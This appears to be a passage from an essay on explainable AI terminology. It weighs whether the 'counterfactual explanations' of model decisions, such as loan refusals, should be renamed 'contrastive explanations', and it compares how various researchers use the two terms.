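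Sentences that could mislead a reader are easy to find. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that counterfactual explanations let people observe causal relationships between inputs and decisions. This is true of the program, but a reader could take it as a claim about the applicant's life. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) mentions counterfactual explanations and fairness tests together and says that such applications often build on the formal foundations of causal inference. Counterfactual fairness does, but the 2017 method for counterfactual explanations uses no causal model of the person. Someone unaware of this might think that a bank had estimated the effect of a raise before it sent the sentence about £45,000.

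How much harm the double use of "counterfactual" does depends on what the program is for. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) calls the double use "somewhat confusing" and describes a comparison by Zednik and Boelsen. When a bank's program makes the loan decisions itself, and the explanation is that twice the income would have led to approval, doubling the income really would change the decision. But when a program estimates the risk of diabetes, an explanation might say that losing weight would have lowered the estimate, even though it might not lower the risk.

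The part about the bank is too generous, because a higher income can come with changes in other features. But the comparison shows that the case for a clearer name is stronger in medicine, because a patient, unlike an applicant, does not benefit from a better prediction if nothing else improves.

The name "contrastive" may not prevent the mistake. Tešić and Hahn's participants gave causal advice after reading sentences labelled only "Explanation". The new name also has a causal meaning. Karimi and colleagues themselves quote Lipton's requirement that an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must cite "a causal difference". Someone who has read Lipton may therefore expect a causal estimate from a "contrastive explanation", just as someone who has read Pearl may expect one from a "counterfactual explanation".

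### Naming the question

Another argument for the new name is that it describes the question people ask. When the engineer asks why the bank refused her, she presumably means why it refused her rather than approved her. Karimi and colleagues take two advantages of contrastive explanations from Miller's work. The foil reveals what the person expected, so the explainer can address that gap in their understanding, and a contrastive explanation may be easier to provide than a recommendation. The name could be worth having just because it reminds developers of the person asking.

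But it's debatable whether these explanations answer a "why" question. According to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), counterfactuals in explainable AI show which changes would achieve the desired prediction, but don't help people understand why they got the present one. The rewriting in the recourse survey has the same weakness, because the engineer asked why the bank refused her, and the rewritten question is what profile would have led to approval.

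*A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods* (2021) makes this difference part of its definitions. There, a contrastive explanation justifies why the output is not different, and a counterfactual explanation describes how the output could be changed. By these definitions, "You earn £30,000 and not £45,000" would be contrastive, and "An income of £45,000 would have been enough" would be counterfactual.

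A defender of the new name could reply that the two sentences contain the same information, and that anyone who hears one can work out the other. This seems right for a single loan decision, but "counterfactual" still describes the bank's sentence more literally.

### Freeing the word for causal inference

If explainable AI gave up "counterfactual", researchers could use it for causal claims only. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, show why someone might want this. They explain image classifiers using concepts that people understand instead of pixels, and they use a structural causal model to work out how changing one concept would affect the others. They then calculate the probability of sufficiency, which for two yes-or-no variables v and w is

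P(w would be 1 under do(v := 1) | v = 0, w = 0).

In a loan application, v could be whether the applicant took the better-paid job and w whether the bank approved the loan. Among people who didn't take the job and didn't get the loan, the formula gives the probability that taking the job would have led to approval.

Bjøru and colleagues reserve "counterfactual explanation" for explanations based on calculations of this kind. They call a similar case with a different prediction a "contrastive explanation", and say they do so to avoid confusion. Avoiding confusion is probably the best argument for the change, because a paper that discusses both ideas needs two names.

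An explanation called "contrastive" may still come from a causal model. Bjøru and colleagues describe some of their own results as "counterfactually sound contrastive" explanations, meaning that they are contrastive and also come from the causal model.

Other researchers would also have to stop using "counterfactual" in different senses. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) considers why a vehicle took road A, and uses "counterfactual" for the statement that it did not take road A, which Miller calls the foil. This usage comes from the literature on contrastive explanation, so adopting more of that literature's vocabulary could make this usage more common.

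Beckers's "counterfactual explanations" are statements within a causal model, but he writes them with "rather than", as in "a salary of $75,000 rather than $85,000". They would count as counterfactual under Bjøru and colleagues' scheme, although their form is contrastive.

### Does the explanation state a difference?

The main objection to the new name is that a contrastive explanation should state the difference that mattered, but many methods return only an altered record. As Miller complained, people then have to find the difference themselves.

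A computer can subtract the original record from the altered one, but the result may include changes that had no effect on the decision. Kaddour and colleagues describe a proposal to treat this difference, x′ − x, as a score for each feature. This works if every change was necessary to reverse the decision, but Karimi and colleagues' definition allows any plausible record that the program approves. Suppose a program uses only income, and the altered record has an income of £45,000 and two more years at the current address. Subtraction would list both changes, although the time at the address had no effect.

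*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) is one example. Under the heading "Counterfactual explanations", it defines a contrastive explanation as the minimal changes needed to alter a decision. To keep its explanations realistic, it then uses the most similar training case with a different label. Two real applicants usually differ in many ways, and most of those differences may be irrelevant to the program. The method therefore returns a comparison, and someone still has to work out which differences explain the decision.

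A bank could meet the objection by checking each change and reporting only those that were needed. If "contrastive explanation" were reserved for explanations that passed this check, readers would know from the name that every reported change was needed. Applying the name to every existing method would be misleading, because some of them don't guarantee this.

### A broader word with several meanings

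"Contrastive" is also the broader term, because Miller uses it both for the explanations he calls counterfactual and for bi-factual explanations, which compare two real cases. McAreavey and Liu use both words in their title, as "contrastive (counterfactual) explanations", because they leave out the bi-factual kind. Replacing "counterfactual explanation" with "contrastive explanation" would therefore make the name less specific.

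Kaddour and colleagues use "contrastive explanations" as a heading for both counterfactual explanations and recourse through minimal interventions. The latter needs a causal model, but other researchers hoped the term would exclude anything that needs one.

Supporters of the new name can answer that bi-factual explanations are rare in explainable AI, so readers will know which kind an author means. That may be true now, but it would become less true if banks started answering questions such as "Why did my neighbour get a loan when I didn't?"

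Philosophers don't agree on one meaning either. The University of Turku blog post *Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"* (2022) distinguishes three, with the example of a friend who bought a house:

| What the explanation contrasts | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened and what might have happened | Why did my friend buy a house rather than not buy one? |
| Two things that both happened | Why did my friend buy a house when I did not? |
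| Possible causes | Did she buy it as an investment, or because her family expected it? |

The writer attributes the difference between the two friends to their jobs. She has a "real job", while the writer is a philosopher and therefore poor. The friends might also own shoes of different colours, but that would not explain the difference, because she would still have bought the house if her shoes had been red. A comparison of two real cases therefore explains the difference only if the right counterfactual is true. If the post is correct, "counterfactual" describes the essential part of the explanation, and "contrastive" could refer to any of three things.

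The term has further meanings in machine learning. In 2018, Dhurandhar and colleagues introduced contrastive explanations that include "pertinent negatives", which are features whose absence matters to the prediction. For example, a program might diagnose flu in a patient who has a fever and a cough but no chills. If adding chills would change the diagnosis to pneumonia, their absence is a pertinent negative. A pertinent negative resembles a counterfactual explanation that can only add to the input, so it would not cover an applicant who needs to reduce a debt.

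In formal explainable AI, which uses logic to derive explanations with guarantees, a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if their values were different. It would name income, for example, but would not give a new value such as £45,000. Contrastive learning is a common way of training models on pairs of similar and dissimilar examples, and is unrelated to explaining decisions to people.

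"Counterfactual" is hardly less ambiguous, and the problem extends beyond these two words. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers and relay the complaint that researchers in the field give similar concepts different names and different concepts the same name. A supporter of the change could also argue that some ambiguities are worse than others. Mistaking one kind of explanation for another usually wastes a few minutes of a researcher's time, while mistaking a fact about a program for a fact about a patient's body could affect the patient's treatment. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how many people the new name would save from the second mistake, which is still untested.

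### The older meaning of "counterfactual"

"If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan" has an untrue "if" clause and says what would have followed. Philosophers such as Lewis called statements of this form counterfactuals long before anyone wrote them as interventions on equations. By that standard, the older name "counterfactual explanation" is correct, and the word "counterfactual" is not reserved for causal statistics.

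The old name, "counterfactual explanation", also pairs naturally with "semifactual explanation". *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) uses both terms in its title. A semifactual explanation has the form "Even if your income had been £35,000, we would still have refused the loan." The imagined outcome is the same as the real one, so there is no contrast between them. Renaming only counterfactual explanations "contrastive" would make it harder to see that both kinds describe how a program responds to changed inputs.

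Those who favour renaming can accept all of this and still object that the word, though correct, misleads people who learned it in another field. But changing an established name makes older papers harder to find, and it might also make the link between the fields harder to notice. Carloni and colleagues say that the use of "counterfactual" in both fields was one of three things that led them to study how causality and explainable AI are related.

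### Other ways to avoid the confusion

Shmueli and colleagues would keep the single word "counterfactual" and define it better. They found that researchers often introduce it with an example but no clear definition. Their if-then definition extends one from 2016 by Glymour and colleagues. In it, the untrue "if" part describes the treatment or the input values, and the "then" part describes the potential outcome.

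This shows why both fields can justifiably use the word. But a reader can't use it to tell which kind of claim an author is making, because the bank's sentence and a structural counterfactual both satisfy it. The author would still have to say whether the "then" part is about the program's prediction or about what would have happened to the person.

Winikoff instead applies the terms "contrastive" and "counterfactual" to questions. He calls "Why did you refuse me instead of approving me?" contrastive and "What would have led you to approve me?" counterfactual. The sentence about £45,000 answers the second question more directly, which supports the old name, "counterfactual explanation".

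Writers can also keep "counterfactual" and qualify it, as in "structural counterfactual" or "backtracking counterfactual". Carloni and colleagues suggest "structural causal explanations" for explanations that follow Pearl's three steps. They otherwise rely on abbreviations, with CFE for the explanation and CF for the causal concept. But abbreviations are risky, because "CE" stands for "counterfactual explanation" in Kaddour and colleagues' survey and for "contrastive explanation" in State and colleagues' paper.

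The table shows what different researchers would call two statements about a refused applicant:

| | "The program would have approved an income of £45,000" | "If the applicant had taken the job, the bank would have approved them" |
|---|---|---|
| Karimi and colleagues | contrastive explanation; also counterfactual explanation | structural counterfactual |
| Kaddour and colleagues | counterfactual explanation, a type of contrastive explanation | structural counterfactual |
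| Carloni and colleagues | counterfactual explanation | counterfactual |
| State and colleagues | contrastive explanation | counterfactual |
| Bjøru and colleagues | contrastive explanation | counterfactual; the basis of a counterfactual explanation |
| Shmueli and colleagues | counterfactual | counterfactual |

Qualifying the noun helps even if few people do it. A reader who sees "structural counterfactual" knows what it means, whatever other authors call the explanation of the program. Bjøru and colleagues' scheme works well within their paper, but it gives "counterfactual explanation" a different meaning from the usual one. If half the field adopted it, readers would have to check every paper for the meaning the author intended. Qualifiers are long, however, and people tend to drop them.

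### What researchers call them now

Nobody seems to have properly counted how often researchers use each name, but the recourse survey has a table of 60 methods from 2014 to 2020. Karimi and colleagues give at least 11 of them names containing "CF", and others, such as DiCE ("diverse counterfactual explanations"), include "counterfactual" in an abbreviation. Two names, CEM and MACEM, are short for versions of a "contrastive explanations method". These methods were published before the survey could have influenced their names, so the table shows only how well established the old name already was.

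Most of the recent examples keep the name "counterfactual explanation". These include *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2024), *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) and the 2026 paper on semifactuals. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) mentions that some authors would not, strictly speaking, call these explanations counterfactuals, but it still uses the abbreviation "CFE".

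Fewer researchers use the new name. Bjøru and colleagues use it, and so does *REASONX*, by State and colleagues, which compares tools and lists DiCE among those that produce "contrastive examples". Beretta adopts both of the recourse survey's terms, shortened to CEx and CRe. State's and Beretta's choices are not independent, because Salvatore Ruggieri co-wrote *REASONX* and co-supervised Beretta's thesis. Beretta has not dropped the old word entirely, since he and two colleagues titled a 2023 paper "User-Driven Counterfactual Generator".
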